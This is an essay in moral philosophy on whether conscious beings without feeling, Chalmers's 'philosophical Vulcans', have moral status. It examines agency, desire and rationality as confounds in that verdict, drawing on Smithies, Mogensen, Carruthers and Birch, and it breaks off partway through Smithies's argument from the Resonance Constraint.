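# Agency, desire and rationality as confounds in intuitions about emotionless conscious beings

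## Conscious beings without feeling, and the verdicts about them

In moral philosophy, an emotionless conscious being is an imagined creature that perceives, thinks and acts but never feels anything good or bad. Philosophers use such creatures to work out which part of a mind makes its owner matter morally. If a being that can feel neither pleasure nor pain would still matter for its own sake, moral standing cannot rest entirely on the capacity to feel them. The best-known version is in the philosopher David Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022), which calls the creatures philosophical Vulcans. Chalmers judges that killing one for a trivial reason would be monstrous, and concludes that consciousness matters morally even without feeling.

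Besides being conscious, a Vulcan has goals and reasons about how to reach them, and most readers will picture it as a person. If a doctor gives a new drug only to patients who are also resting in bed, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug or the rest cured them. The bed rest is a confound, a feature that varies together with the one being tested and could explain the result instead. Agency, desire and rationality may likewise be confounds in the judgment about Vulcans. Finding out requires first knowing exactly what the case contains.

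### The terms

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it when there is something it is like to be that being, and there is presumably nothing it is like to be a coffee cup. 80,000 Hours' 2019 podcast interview, *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, opens with everyday examples: the smell of coffee, the warmth of the cup, and the sound of housemates arguing about a film. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers distinguishes sensory consciousness (seeing, hearing), affective consciousness, cognitive consciousness (the experience of thinking) and agentive consciousness (the experience of acting).

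Affect, or affective consciousness, is experience that feels good or bad, such as the pain of a burnt hand or the joy of meeting an old friend. Valence is the positive or negative character of such a state, so the pain has negative valence and the joy has positive valence. Plenty of experience seems to lack both affect and valence. *Reality+* gives the examples of looking at a building and thinking about a meeting at work, which one can do without feeling good or bad about it.

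A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the neighbour, as denting their car would, but what the kick does to the dog would matter even if the dog had no owner. Moral status may come in degrees. Full status, the kind ordinary humans have, brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that presumption normally holds even when killing the being would save several others like it. Any lesser status is partial. Many people think there is some reason not to kill a rabbit in a medical experiment, for example, but a much weaker one than if the subject were human.

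A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go better or worse, such as a child, who is worse off with a fever. When rain ruins a laptop, that is bad for its owner but, on most views, not for the laptop. Welfare and moral status are different ideas, but writers often tie them together. Chalmers finds it natural to say that a being has moral status if and only if it is capable of well-being. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* (2025), rejects Chalmers's verdict on Vulcans but still takes it as common ground that all and only welfare subjects have moral status.

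### Two forms of sentientism

Sentientism is, roughly, the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. Some writers call any conscious being sentient, while others reserve the word for beings that can experience suffering or enjoyment. Chalmers therefore distinguishes affective sentientism, on which moral status depends on the capacity for affect, from consciousness sentientism, on which it depends on the capacity for consciousness of any kind.

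Affective sentientism goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *A Utilitarian View*, an excerpt from his *Principles of Morals and Legislation* of 1789, he complains that jurists had degraded animals "into the class of things". He argues that the number of a creature's legs, its hairiness and its inability to reason or talk cannot justify abandoning it to a tormentor. A grown horse or dog, he points out, is more rational and easier to communicate with than a month-old baby. For Bentham, what matters is whether the creature can suffer. He contrasted suffering with reason and speech because he wanted to include animals, so his question did not address the case Chalmers later built, a being that reasons, talks and has experiences but cannot suffer.

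In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer turned Bentham's question into an explicit condition: a being must be capable of suffering and enjoyment to have any interests. Joseph Moore's *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?* (2023) explains that by "interests" Singer means what philosophers now more often call welfare. Moore notes that Singer kept the claim in the 2023 revised edition without giving it new support, although few specialists on well-being now think it consists only of pleasure and pain. Moore also objects that the condition wrongly excludes even plants, since sunlight and water are good for a plant whether or not it feels anything.

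The two forms of sentientism agree about most familiar cases. Both grant moral status to humans and dogs and deny it to cups. Chalmers thinks that affect is among the most evolutionarily primitive forms of consciousness, and so that most or all conscious animals probably have it. He sees a larger practical difference between the views in artificial intelligence, where perception and thought may become conscious before anything like pleasure or pain does. But separating the two views clearly requires a being that is certainly conscious and certainly without affect, and the easiest way to get one is to stipulate it.

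### The philosophical Vulcan

A philosophical Vulcan is a conscious creature with no capacity for pleasure, pain, happiness, suffering or any other valenced state. Chalmers discussed Vulcans in a 2019 interview and in *Reality+* (2022), and he could draw on similar earlier cases. Galen Strawson had described "Aldebaranians", who have sensations, beliefs and thoughts but no affect, to study the link between affect and desire. Peter Carruthers had invented Phenumb, a man who feels pain but gets no feeling from the satisfaction or frustration of his desires. The fullest treatment of Vulcans is "Sentience and Moral Status", the first chapter of *The Importance of Being Conscious* (Oxford University Press, 2026), edited by Geoffrey Lee and Adam Pautz.

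The name "philosophical Vulcan" comes from Star Trek and is slightly misleading, because the Vulcans of the series have emotions that they have learned to control. They feel at least mild pleasures and pains, they are overcome by lust every seven years, and the most famous of them, Mr. Spock, is half human. A philosophical Vulcan would have no positive or negative feelings at all, and no known human being is like that either. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who does not feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of positive experience. By contrast, people with anhedonia, a syndrome that often accompanies severe depression, feel little or no pleasure.

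The Vulcan in *Reality+* still has a busy mental life, with several senses and a stream of conscious thought about complicated matters. It does not behave exactly like a human, since it never eats well for enjoyment and, as Chalmers adds in the later paper, never shows anger or joy. But it may want to advance science, help the people around it, raise a family or make money, and it may also act from self-interest. It pursues these goals because it judges them valuable and important. Whether such motives count as desires is disputed, but Chalmers includes the goals in the case.

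Vulcans are hard to imagine properly, and Smithies lists some ways of getting them wrong. One is to take away bodily pleasure but leave intellectual pleasure. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Fred Feldman, an injured motorcyclist, numb from a powerful anaesthetic, is pleased that he survived the crash. A Vulcan could not be pleased about that, or about a finished proof. Another mistake is to imagine a person with muted feelings, like Mr. Spock. A third is to leave in the slight pleasure or displeasure that comes with wanting something. (Smithies counts the feeling of desire as a kind of pleasure or displeasure, though not everyone would.) In the 80,000 Hours interview, Chalmers conceded that when he pictures Vulcans reasoning and choosing, he may be tacitly picturing some affect as well, because on certain views success in action always feels a little good and a contradiction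 a little bad. He still thought he could imagine a being with no significant affect.

A more drastic objection is that Vulcans are impossible, because every conscious state involves some affect. Chalmers answers that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem to involve little or no affect, and that standard scientific models of affect allow for neutral states as well as positive and negative ones. He adds that if there are positive and negative states, it is hard to deny that there is a neutral point between them.

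### Chalmers's verdicts

The main case is a trolley problem in which a runaway trolley must kill either an ordinary conscious human on one track or five Vulcans on the other. Chalmers judges that one should not kill the five Vulcans to save the human.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers also asks whether it would be acceptable to kill a whole planet of Vulcans to save one human with ordinary feelings. He thinks the answer is obviously no.

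Chalmers then considers a case in which no human life is at stake. Someone can save an hour on the way to work by killing a Vulcan. Chalmers calls that monstrous, whether or not the Vulcan has any happiness or suffering ahead of it. He assumes that this Vulcan wants to go on living, but he reaches the same verdict about killing one that does not care whether it lives or dies.

Some of these verdicts commit him to much more than others. If lives simply add up, the refusal to kill five Vulcans for one human fits any view on which a Vulcan counts for more than a fifth of a human. The planet case requires a far lower minimum weight, and the hour's travel case requires only that a Vulcan's life outweigh a small convenience, which might also be true of a dog's life. None of these verdicts shows by itself that Vulcans have full moral status.

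Chalmers also holds that Vulcan lives matter about as much as human lives, and in the same way. The case that bears most directly on this judgment is a forced choice between one human and one Vulcan. There he allows that affect might favor the human, for instance if the human's future is likely to be full of joy. But he considers killing a Vulcan roughly as bad as killing a human, and far worse than killing a chicken or a tree. These views are consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, beings of equal status can stand to lose different amounts by dying, and the difference can affect whom one ought to save. Chalmers would not want to become a Vulcan himself, and he says that affect makes his own life better. He denies only that affect is what makes a being count morally.

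Chalmers admits that this view starts as a brute intuition, but he also argues for it. He imagines conscious humans whose feelings are real but tiny, so that the best and worst moments of their lives differ only slightly. Someone who thinks Vulcans do not matter has to say how much these people matter. If they matter as much as anyone, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling should make such a large moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, it seems that actual people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers finds monstrous too.

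The argument has some force against the view that a person's importance increases with the strength of their feelings. It is weaker against the view that a person matters simply because they can feel, since any threshold will separate cases that differ only slightly. It also doesn't show which of the Vulcan's other features makes it matter, because the low-affect human has all of them too, including plans, opinions, reasons to act and perhaps a career.

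In 2019, Robert Wiblin, one of the two interviewers for 80,000 Hours, said he shared the intuition that killing Vulcans is bad but doubted its source. Chalmers had compared the Vulcan with the philosophical zombie, a being as much like a human as possible but without consciousness. People tend to be more willing to sacrifice the zombie. Wiblin suspected that they picture zombies as objects and Vulcans as agents that have preferences and will resist being thwarted. If he is right, agency as well as consciousness may contribute to the difference between the two verdicts.

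Chalmers's later account does not attribute the Vulcan's moral status to consciousness alone either. He is unsure whether a bare capacity to see light or hear sound would give a being moral status, and he says that the experiences of thinking and acting probably give the Vulcan its status. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Andreas Mogensen argues that autonomy can ground moral standing even in a being that is not a welfare subject. A Vulcan that governs its own conduct by rational reflection would have autonomy too. It also has goals, can reason, is a person and, if motives without feeling count, has desires. It is therefore unclear which of these features the verdict about the Vulcan depends on.

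## What a verdict about an emotionless being can show

A verdict that Vulcans matter morally can refute a theory of moral status even if nobody knows which feature of Vulcans prompts it. Affective sentientism holds that all beings with the capacity for affect have moral status, and that only those beings do. A single being that matters without that capacity refutes the second claim, just as a bat refutes the claim that only birds can fly, even if we don't know how bats fly. But a Vulcan that matters does not show that every conscious being matters, just as a bat does not show that every furry animal can fly.

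Chalmers thinks affective sentientism is close to obviously false, but he rejects only its claim that a capacity for affect is necessary for moral status. He firmly accepts that such a capacity is sufficient. He is much more tentative about whether consciousness of any kind is sufficient. By his own account, he wavered in *Reality+* between the claim that all and only conscious beings matter and the weaker claim that only conscious beings do, partly because he was unsure about very simple minds.

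What the verdict refutes also depends on how strong it is. If a Vulcan matters at all, affect is not necessary for partial moral status. Someone could accept that and still hold that thoughts and goals give a being only some protection, and that full status requires affect. This compromise is consistent with the judgment that it is wrong for a commuter to kill a Vulcan to save an hour, but Chalmers's judgment that killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human counts against it.

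The step from Vulcans to all conscious beings is much harder. Smithies points out that Chalmers's definition of a Vulcan, a conscious creature with no valenced states, also covers a creature that drifts along the ocean floor and passively takes in its surroundings. "Vulcans matter" is therefore ambiguous. People who hear the story judge that the scientist with a family and a career matters, but showing that consciousness is sufficient for mattering requires the claim that everything that meets the definition matters.

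Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, describes how someone defending the value of consciousness might credit a Vulcan's experiences with value that belongs to its thinking. Chalmers stresses that the Vulcan has a rich conscious life, and a rich mental life usually involves sophisticated thinking. Shepherd also quotes Luke Roelofs, who attributes the force of the Vulcan case to seeing Vulcans "as agents like me".

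### Seven rules and four cases

The table below shows how little a single verdict can tell us about who matters. Each row is a possible rule for who matters, and each column is a being we can apply it to. "Agency" here covers having goals, reasoning about them and acting on them. A Vulcan has consciousness and agency but no feeling. A zombie has only agency, assuming that an unconscious being can have any. A perception-only mind has only consciousness. The last being has feelings, such as pain or pleasure, and is therefore conscious, but it has no goals and never acts on what it feels.

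| A being matters if it has... | Vulcan | Zombie | Perception-only mind | Feeling being without goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feeling | no | no | no | yes |
| consciousness | yes | no | yes | yes |
| agency | yes | yes | no | no |
| consciousness with agency | yes | no | no | no |
| feeling, or consciousness with agency | yes | no | no | yes |
| feeling or agency | yes | yes | no | yes |
| consciousness or agency | yes | yes | yes | yes |

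All seven rules give moral status to ordinary humans, and none give it to cups. The verdict that Vulcans matter eliminates only the first rule. Three of the remaining six also give moral status to zombies, so the verdict does not even show that consciousness is necessary for moral status.

The other columns distinguish the rules that remain. If Vulcans matter and zombies do not, three rules are possible: consciousness, consciousness with agency, and either feeling or consciousness with agency. If a perception-only mind also matters, the rule must be consciousness. Otherwise, the verdict on the feeling being without goals decides between the other two. If zombies do matter, the verdicts on the same two beings distinguish the remaining three rules. Every row is different, so the four verdicts together always identify a single rule.

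Few people would dispute that a being with feelings but no goals matters morally. Smithies discusses the philosopher Andrew Lee's example of a creature alone in its universe whose entire experience is pain, and thinks it would be better for this creature not to exist. If the creature matters, agency isn't necessary for moral status, even if agency is what makes a Vulcan matter. There may be more than one basis for moral status. Mogensen, for example, argues that being a welfare subject and being autonomous can each confer it.

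These seven are all but one of the rules one can build from the three features, provided that gaining a feature never makes a being lose its status. The remaining rule requires both feeling and agency. It would exclude Lee's creature, and the Vulcan verdict would eliminate the rule too.

The table leaves out partial status, so someone who thinks that full and partial status depend on different features would have to fill it in twice. Chalmers, for example, is attracted to the view that any consciousness is enough for partial status, but that full status requires conscious thought. The table also treats agency as one thing. If a being can have desire, rationality or self-government without the others, there are many more possible rules, and verdicts about these four beings won't be enough to tell them all apart.

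### Why subtraction can fail

A more direct method would be to compare the Vulcan with the zombie and attribute any difference in our verdicts to consciousness. Moral philosophers often reason from such pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a famous pair that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels judged that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

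Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) objects to the general form of this inference. According to the encyclopedia entry, Kagan argued that the inference works only if a factor that matters in any case makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ in that factor alone. That assumes the moral status of an act is a sum of separate contributions from each factor. Kagan asked why the factors should add up and not, say, multiply. Everyday values often don't add up. For example, *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) notes that a knife and fork are very useful together but of limited use apart.

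Suppose a being matters if and only if it has both consciousness and agency, and that a being scores 1 if it matters and 0 if it does not. The Vulcan scores 1 and the zombie scores 0, so consciousness appears to be worth 1. But a perception-only mind and a cup both score 0, so in that comparison consciousness appears to be worth 0. Agency likewise appears to be worth 1 when we compare the Vulcan with the perception-only mind, and 0 when we compare the zombie with the cup.

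Adding fixed weights for consciousness and agency cannot reproduce a rule that requires both. Let *c* be 1 if a being is conscious and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1 if it has agency and 0 if not. On this rule, the being's status is *c* × *a*. An additive rule would need weights *v* and *w* such that *vc* + *wa* always equals *c* × *a*. The perception-only mind is conscious but lacks agency, and it scores 0, so *v* must be 0. The zombie has agency but isn't conscious, and it also scores 0, so *w* must be 0. But then the Vulcan, which has both, scores 0 instead of 1. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that what one factor contributes depends on whether the other is present.

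Subtraction can also make a feature seem less important than it is. If consciousness and agency are each enough for a being to matter, a Vulcan that loses one still matters because of the other. Someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A doctor testing a drug that may work only in resting patients has the same problem. The doctor has to compare patients who get both the drug and rest, only the drug, only rest, or neither. The matching cases for consciousness and agency are the Vulcan (both), the zombie (agency only), the perception-only mind (consciousness only) and the cup (neither).

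Some philosophers hold that desire and consciousness interact. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that a zombie can have desires without feeling. He has the intuition that such desires are enough to give a conscious creature moral status, but he has no matching intuition about a zombie, though he calls his views on zombies unsettled.

Birch (2022) reaches a similar position by trying to reconcile two intuitions. It seems wrong to destroy a Vulcan for no reason, yet if an animal's only experience is of slight brightness, that experience hardly seems to give its interests extra weight. Birch proposes that consciousness makes a moral difference when a being's experience registers that something has promoted or thwarted its interests. The Vulcan has interests because it endorses goals on reflection, and it is aware of whether those goals are being advanced. The animal's experience of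 brightness doesn't register any effect on its interests. Birch gives higher priority to conscious beings' interests but leaves open whether unconscious beings might have some status too.

Shepherd disagrees, because he sees no value in conscious registration as such. Noticing that the sun is setting is not valuable in itself, and he asks why consciously registering an interest should be any different. He rejects an answer modelled on the philosopher G. E. Moore's "organic wholes", whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. His reasons are that zombies can register interests too, and that it is ad hoc to say consciousness and agency count only together.

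Part of this criticism fails, because two things that matter only in combination should each look unimportant alone. And a zombie registers its interests without any experience of doing so, which is the difference Birch thinks is important. But Shepherd is right that Birch has not explained why conscious registration is special. Birch concedes this and suggests that there may be no deeper reason.

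Mogensen describes another version, in which consciousness is an enabling condition. On this view, a being's autonomy is the reason not to interfere with it, but only if the being is conscious. Somewhat similarly, a promise gives people a reason to act only if nobody forced them to make it. Mogensen worries that the view resembles a prejudice against the unconscious, since it counts against interfering with a conscious being but not against the same interference with an unconscious one. The strength of this worry depends on whether consciousness is a relevant difference between the two beings, which is what the two sides disagree about.

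### Turning down the feelings

Chalmers's argument from humans with a very narrow range of feeling has the same limits as the verdict it supports. In a thought experiment, a dial reduces how good or bad a person's experiences can feel from normal to zero, while the person keeps the same job, friends, opinions and plans. Because only the capacity for good or bad feeling changes, at zero the person loses moral status under the table's first rule but keeps it under the other six.

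The loss of feeling can also be imagined in a creature on the ocean floor that perceives its surroundings, takes a faint pleasure in warmth and has no goals. If that pleasure disappeared, a loss of moral status would seem less odd than it does in the human case. One natural explanation is that such a faint pleasure never gave the creature much status. Yet a human whose feelings are just as faint seems to matter as much as anyone. If both judgments are right, most of the human's status must come from something the creature lacks. That might be agency or conscious thought. It might also be membership of the human species, since Chalmers describes the people in his argument as humans, and readers may favor their own species.

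A defender of affective sentientism can also explain why the last turn of the dial should matter so much. Smithies holds that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no positive or negative attitude towards anything. On his view, the last turn removes much more than a tiny amount of pleasure, because afterwards nothing matters to the person.

Chalmers's preferred view faces a similar question about the line between the simplest conscious being and an unconscious one. As Mogensen notes, *Reality+* softens this line by suggesting that systems with minimal consciousness, perhaps ants, have only minimal moral status. But many philosophers doubt that consciousness comes in degrees. If it doesn't, a defender of consciousness will have to say that the step from none to some is a difference in kind, which is the answer Smithies gives about feeling. So a dislike of sudden drops in moral status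 does not by itself favour consciousness over affect.

### Imagining the right being

Not everyone shares this verdict. Shepherd cites the philosopher David DeGrazia, who imagined angels that are conscious, have no feelings, and aim to do certain things simply because they are right. DeGrazia judged that these angels lack moral status, because a being has nothing at stake if it does not care emotionally about its aims. Shepherd finds both this judgment and Chalmers's opposite one somewhat compelling. Careful people who disagree about a case like this may be imagining different beings.

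Smithies lists three mistakes that would all make a Vulcan seem to matter more than it does: leaving in intellectual pleasure, leaving in the feeling of desire, and imagining muted feelings. Intellectual pleasure is easy to overlook if one thinks of pleasure as a sensation. Smithies thinks all pleasure is an attitude, that of being pleased about something. The pleasure of a warm bath is a special case, in which one is pleased about a sensation or what it represents.

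Smithies argues that emotions and felt desires are also ways of being pleased or displeased. He takes amusement to be pleasure about whatever is funny, and fear to be displeasure about whatever is frightening. To feel a desire, on this view, is to take pleasure in the thought of having something or displeasure in the thought of going without it.

An earlier draft of Smithies's *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status* left open whether emotion and desire always come down to pleasure and displeasure. One problem case was unrequited love, which can feel unpleasant even though it presents the loved person in a positive light. In the later version, Smithies replies that the lover enjoys imagining that the love is returned and suffers from knowing that it is not, which makes the experience bittersweet.

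This disagreement doesn't matter for Vulcans, since by definition they have no valenced states of any kind. They can still make value judgments. A Vulcan parent can judge that a child's illness is terrible and act on that judgment, but cannot feel worried.

Readers of the narrow-range argument are especially likely to imagine reduced feeling instead of none. They first consider a person who feels almost nothing, and if they don't then imagine the remaining feeling gone, both of their verdicts will be about that same person.

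How often people make these mistakes is an empirical question, and other mistakes would lead them to underrate the being's moral status. Shepherd suggests that a sceptic might regard Vulcans and angels as morally no different from a supercomputer that solves difficult problems. But most people picture a supercomputer as unconscious, so the comparison may lead them to imagine a being that lacks consciousness as well as feeling. Picturing the Vulcan's life as bleak is also a mistake, because bleakness is a feeling.

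Spelling the case out can guard against Smithies's three mistakes. A Vulcan hears the trolley coming and works out that it is about to die. It judges that its research is important and will now remain unfinished. It feels no fear, regret or frustration, and it would have felt no satisfaction if the research had succeeded. Anyone who still thinks it monstrous to kill this being to save an hour is probably not tacitly attributing feelings to it.

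But Smithies also suspects, more broadly, that people confuse humanlike Vulcans with the humans they resemble. More careful description does less to address this suspicion, because the Vulcan in the example still does research and most readers will still picture a person.

### Moral status and derived significance

Smithies raises another objection, which applies even to someone who imagines the Vulcan correctly. Things without moral status can still matter morally because of their effects on beings that have it. It would be monstrous to destroy a beautiful rainforest or a valuable artwork for one's own convenience, although neither is conscious and no form of sentientism grants either moral status. So even if it is monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour, it does not follow that the Vulcan has moral status.

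Smithies uses the same distinction to explain why Chalmers hesitates to destroy a whole planet of zombies to save one chicken. He argues that if conscious beings value the zombies highly enough, it may sometimes be permissible to accept some loss of conscious life to preserve them. He adds that Vulcans could matter in this derived way even more easily than zombies.

The comparison with a rainforest suits the commuter case much better than the trolley case. Few people would let someone die to save five paintings, but Chalmers would let a human die to save five Vulcans. Smithies could explain that as derived significance only if somebody valued the Vulcans enormously, and Chalmers's story includes no such person.

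Chalmers replies that Smithies has described the wrong intuition. Chalmers judges that Vulcans matter about as much as humans do and in much the same way, which nobody thinks about a rainforest. He also excludes derived significance by supposing that the Vulcan's death has no consequences for any other being with moral status. He thinks that killing it would still be just about as bad.

Mogensen makes a similar change, stipulating that no sentient individual in the imagined world values Vulcans. He still has the intuition that someone who kills Vulcans to get treats for hamsters acts wrongly.

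This answers the charge as Smithies states it, but an intuition might survive the same stipulation even when it concerns something with no moral status, such as the rainforest. If nobody valued the rainforest or would ever visit it, and someone burned it down to save an hour, many people might still feel that the fire had destroyed something worth keeping.

Smithies discusses G. E. Moore's comparison of two worlds without conscious beings, one exceedingly beautiful and the other a heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better, though it is not better for anyone. Smithies accepts that conscious life may have intrinsic value in a similar way, and that the lives of Vulcans may therefore have some. Chalmers and Mogensen exclude the value that Vulcans have for others, but their stipulations do not exclude this kind of value.

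A being can also have moral status without being a welfare subject. Smithies assumes that the two go together, and suggests that anyone who disagrees can restate the debate in terms of welfare. Verdicts about killing would be weak evidence in that debate, because an act can wrong people without making their lives go worse. In one of Mogensen's examples, secretly adding meat to a vegan housemate's stew is wrong even if it benefits the housemate. Mogensen thinks that Vulcans have moral status although nothing can benefit or harm them, and his verdict about the hamster treats is compatible with that. Chalmers says that he often has clearer intuitions about moral status than about well-being.

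Two further questions may help to distinguish a being with moral status from a thing that is merely valuable. The first is whether a replacement would make up for the loss. If a Vulcan's life were valuable only in the way that beauty is, then killing one Vulcan and creating another with an equally rich mind would leave nothing to regret. That conclusion seems wrong, or at least as wrong as it would be for humans. The second is whether consent matters. Mogensen asks whether it would be acceptable to kill such agents without their consent, whereas a rainforest can't consent or refuse. If a Vulcan's refusal makes killing it worse, the killing wrongs the Vulcan itself, and the Vulcan's will is part of the explanation. This assumes that a being without feeling can want or refuse anything.

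## Whether goals without feeling are desires, and whether they carry the verdict

If killing Chalmers's Vulcans seems wrong because they have goals, desire explains the verdict and consciousness may have little to do with it. But some philosophers deny that a being without feelings can want anything, and others think that wanting without feeling has no moral importance.

### Two theories of desire

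On the motivational theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Smithies quotes Robert Stalnaker's classic 1984 formulation, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. A woman who wants coffee may open an empty cupboard because she thinks there is coffee in it, and opening it would have got her coffee if she had been right. Stalnaker defined belief in a matching way, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true, and neither definition mentions feeling.

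On the motivational theory of desire, a Vulcan that designs experiments and revises them when they fail wants to advance science, and so does a zombie that behaves the same way. Galen Strawson's affectless Aldebaranians have motivating states that combine with information about their surroundings to make them move as if towards goals. Strawson thought these states were functionally very similar to desires, but on the motivational theory they are desires.

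On an affective theory of desire, goals without feeling are not desires, because wanting something essentially involves a disposition to feel something about it. One version holds that a person who wants a promotion is disposed to feel pleased when she believes she has it. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues instead that she is disposed to feel pleasure in the promotion when she imagines it. The two versions could give different results for someone who daydreams happily about a promotion for years and feels nothing when it comes. Both imply that Vulcans and Aldebaranians have no desires.

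Perhaps the word "desire" has two meanings. Mogensen notes that in one sense people desire any outcome they intentionally act to bring about, while in another the outcome must evoke some positive feeling under the right conditions. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, similarly distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense from being genuinely attracted to it. For example, most people who go to the dentist want to go only in the behavioural sense.

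Chalmers follows Melinda Vadas's 1984 distinction between affective and non-affective desires, and he accepts both kinds. An affective desire rests on feeling, as when someone wants fine food because they will enjoy it. A non-affective desire rests on judging something worthwhile, and Chalmers thinks his own desire to advance science may be one. Vulcans have only non-affective desires, which he considers about as morally significant as affective ones.

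If motives can exist both with and without feeling, the important question is whether a motive without feeling gives a being something to lose, or gives anyone else a reason to help it. It matters little which kind we call desires.

### Whether judgment can motivate without feeling

There may be no motives without feeling. In a lecture passage that Chalmers quotes, Kant supposed that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would understand everything but would not be moved by any of it. Hume held that motivation requires passions, though he also wrote of "cool passions", which may not involve feeling. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things without any associated feeling. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who in 1996 distinguished "wanting" from "liking". On Berridge's account, separate brain systems produce motivation and affect, and each can operate without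 the other.

This evidence only partly supports the possibility of Vulcans. An animal that wants something without liking it on one occasion still has the capacity to like things. Chalmers therefore has to extend the claim from motivation without affect to motivation in a being with no capacity for affect, which he sees no reason in principle to think impossible. Berridge's distinction also fits some motives better than others. An animal can be drawn to food it does not enjoy without judging that the food is worth having, whereas Vulcans are supposed to be moved by such judgments.

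Mogensen argues that the popular Humean theory of motivation doesn't rule out a Vulcan acting for reasons. According to the theory, a reason that moves someone to act always combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. If all desires involved feeling, a Vulcan could never act for a reason. But Mogensen says that the theory's most prominent defenders either don't define desire by feeling or apply the theory only to human psychology. They can also allow that, in some possible minds, a single state is both a belief that something is good and a desire for it.

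Human psychology may still mislead people who try to imagine such a mind. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, Carruthers claims that pleasure and displeasure play a role in nearly all decision making. He also distinguishes affective desires from goal states and criticizes many philosophers for conflating them. The distinction helps Chalmers, since a Vulcan could have goal states without affective desires. But if nearly every decision involves valence, readers have almost no experience of choosing without it. Shepherd mentions feelings that are easy to overlook, such as mental effort, curiosity and the sense that one's thinking is going smoothly. He agrees that human thought is full of these, but doubts that every possible thinker must have them.

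Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, is doubtful about Vulcans that are as complex as people and behave fairly normally. He takes the possibility of experience without pleasure or pain more seriously in animals with simpler nervous systems, and for a time he wondered whether insects were like this. If he is right, the most believable Vulcans are also the least likely to prompt Chalmers's verdict, because insects don't have projects such as research.

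### Phenumb

Carruthers created an early case of desire without the usual feelings to examine whether sympathy for most animals could be appropriate even if, as he believed, their mental states have no subjective feel. He argues in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) that it can, because the most basic psychological harm is the thwarting of a desire, not any kind of experience.

Carruthers begins with pain. A pure masochist, who welcomes the sensation of pain for its own sake, seems conceivable. Some patients on certain types of morphine report that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. He concludes that pain is bad only because people want not to have it. But DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, describes one brain system that registers the location and intensity of a harmful stimulus, and another that both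 registers unpleasantness and motivates action. If the drug suppresses the second system, the patients no longer want the pain to stop, but they also no longer find it unpleasant. We can't tell from their reports which of these changes stopped the pain from being bad.

Carruthers's imagined character Phenumb is meant to separate desire from feeling. Success and failure bring him no feelings, though his other experiences, including pain, are normal and his desires are conscious. He knows when he has failed, and he may say that the goal would have been worth achieving. Carruthers thinks it obviously appropriate to sympathise with Phenumb when a project fails, and to help him when he asks. The help is meant to get him what he wants, not to make him feel better, since it won't.

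Not every unsatisfied desire is a harm on this account. Carruthers imagines a woman who has left Earth forever on a rocket without a radio, after commissioning a statue of her late husband. Lightning destroys the statue. He thinks she suffers no harm, because she will never know. A desire is frustrated in the way that harms when it is active together with the belief that its object has not come about. This definition does not require the creature to have feelings or to be aware of the desire. Carruthers also measures a desire's importance without reference to feelings, by which desires the creature would satisfy first and how much it would give up to satisfy them.

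He then asks whether it matters that Phenumb's desires are conscious, and finds it hard to see why it should, because the desire itself is frustrated, not Phenumb's knowledge that he has it. On this view, desire explains the verdict about an emotionless being, and consciousness adds little or nothing.

Phenumb is a weaker test than he first appears, because Carruthers removes only the feelings that accompany success and failure. Phenumb might still enjoy looking forward to finishing a project, and on Smithies's theory, which ties desire to pleasure in imagined outcomes, that would be enough for him to want to finish it. He can also feel pain, so he would normally have moral status under affective sentientism anyway. The case supports the claim that someone can suffer a setback without feeling disappointed, but it does not show that a being with no feelings at all can suffer one.

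### The Resonance Constraint

Smithies argues that such a being cannot, based on a principle about welfare. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. Philosophers call this the Resonance Constraint. Suppose someone claims that opera is good for a man who has no interest in it, would have none even if he understood it perfectly, and gets nothing else from it. The constraint rules this out, because the man would be alienated from his own good. The constraint still allows welfare to include more than pleasure or satisfied desires. One could hold that friendship is objectively good for people but that nobody can have a friendship while being wholly indifferent to it.

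Railton's wording leaves open what sort of attitude is required. Smithies thinks it need not be a desire, because a primitive creature might feel pleasure without desiring anything. The attitude need not motivate action either. Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", who care about the weather but are not disposed to do anything about it. David Lewis described a madman whose pain gives him no motive to relieve it, though it is surely still bad for him.

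Smithies concludes that the attitudes relevant to welfare are those that give their owner justifying reasons for action. A justifying reason makes an act reasonable given what the agent has reason to believe. For example, someone who prefers gin to vodka has a reason to order gin. If the gin contains gasoline without her knowing, ordering it will turn out badly, but it is still a reasonable thing to do. Such a reason differs from a mere cause of behaviour, such as a muscle spasm that makes her knock over the glass.

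The argument against Vulcans is then short:

1. A being is a welfare subject only if it has intrinsic desires, or similar attitudes, that give it justifying reasons for action.
2. Such attitudes give justifying reasons only by disposing their owner to feel pleasure in what the attitudes are about.
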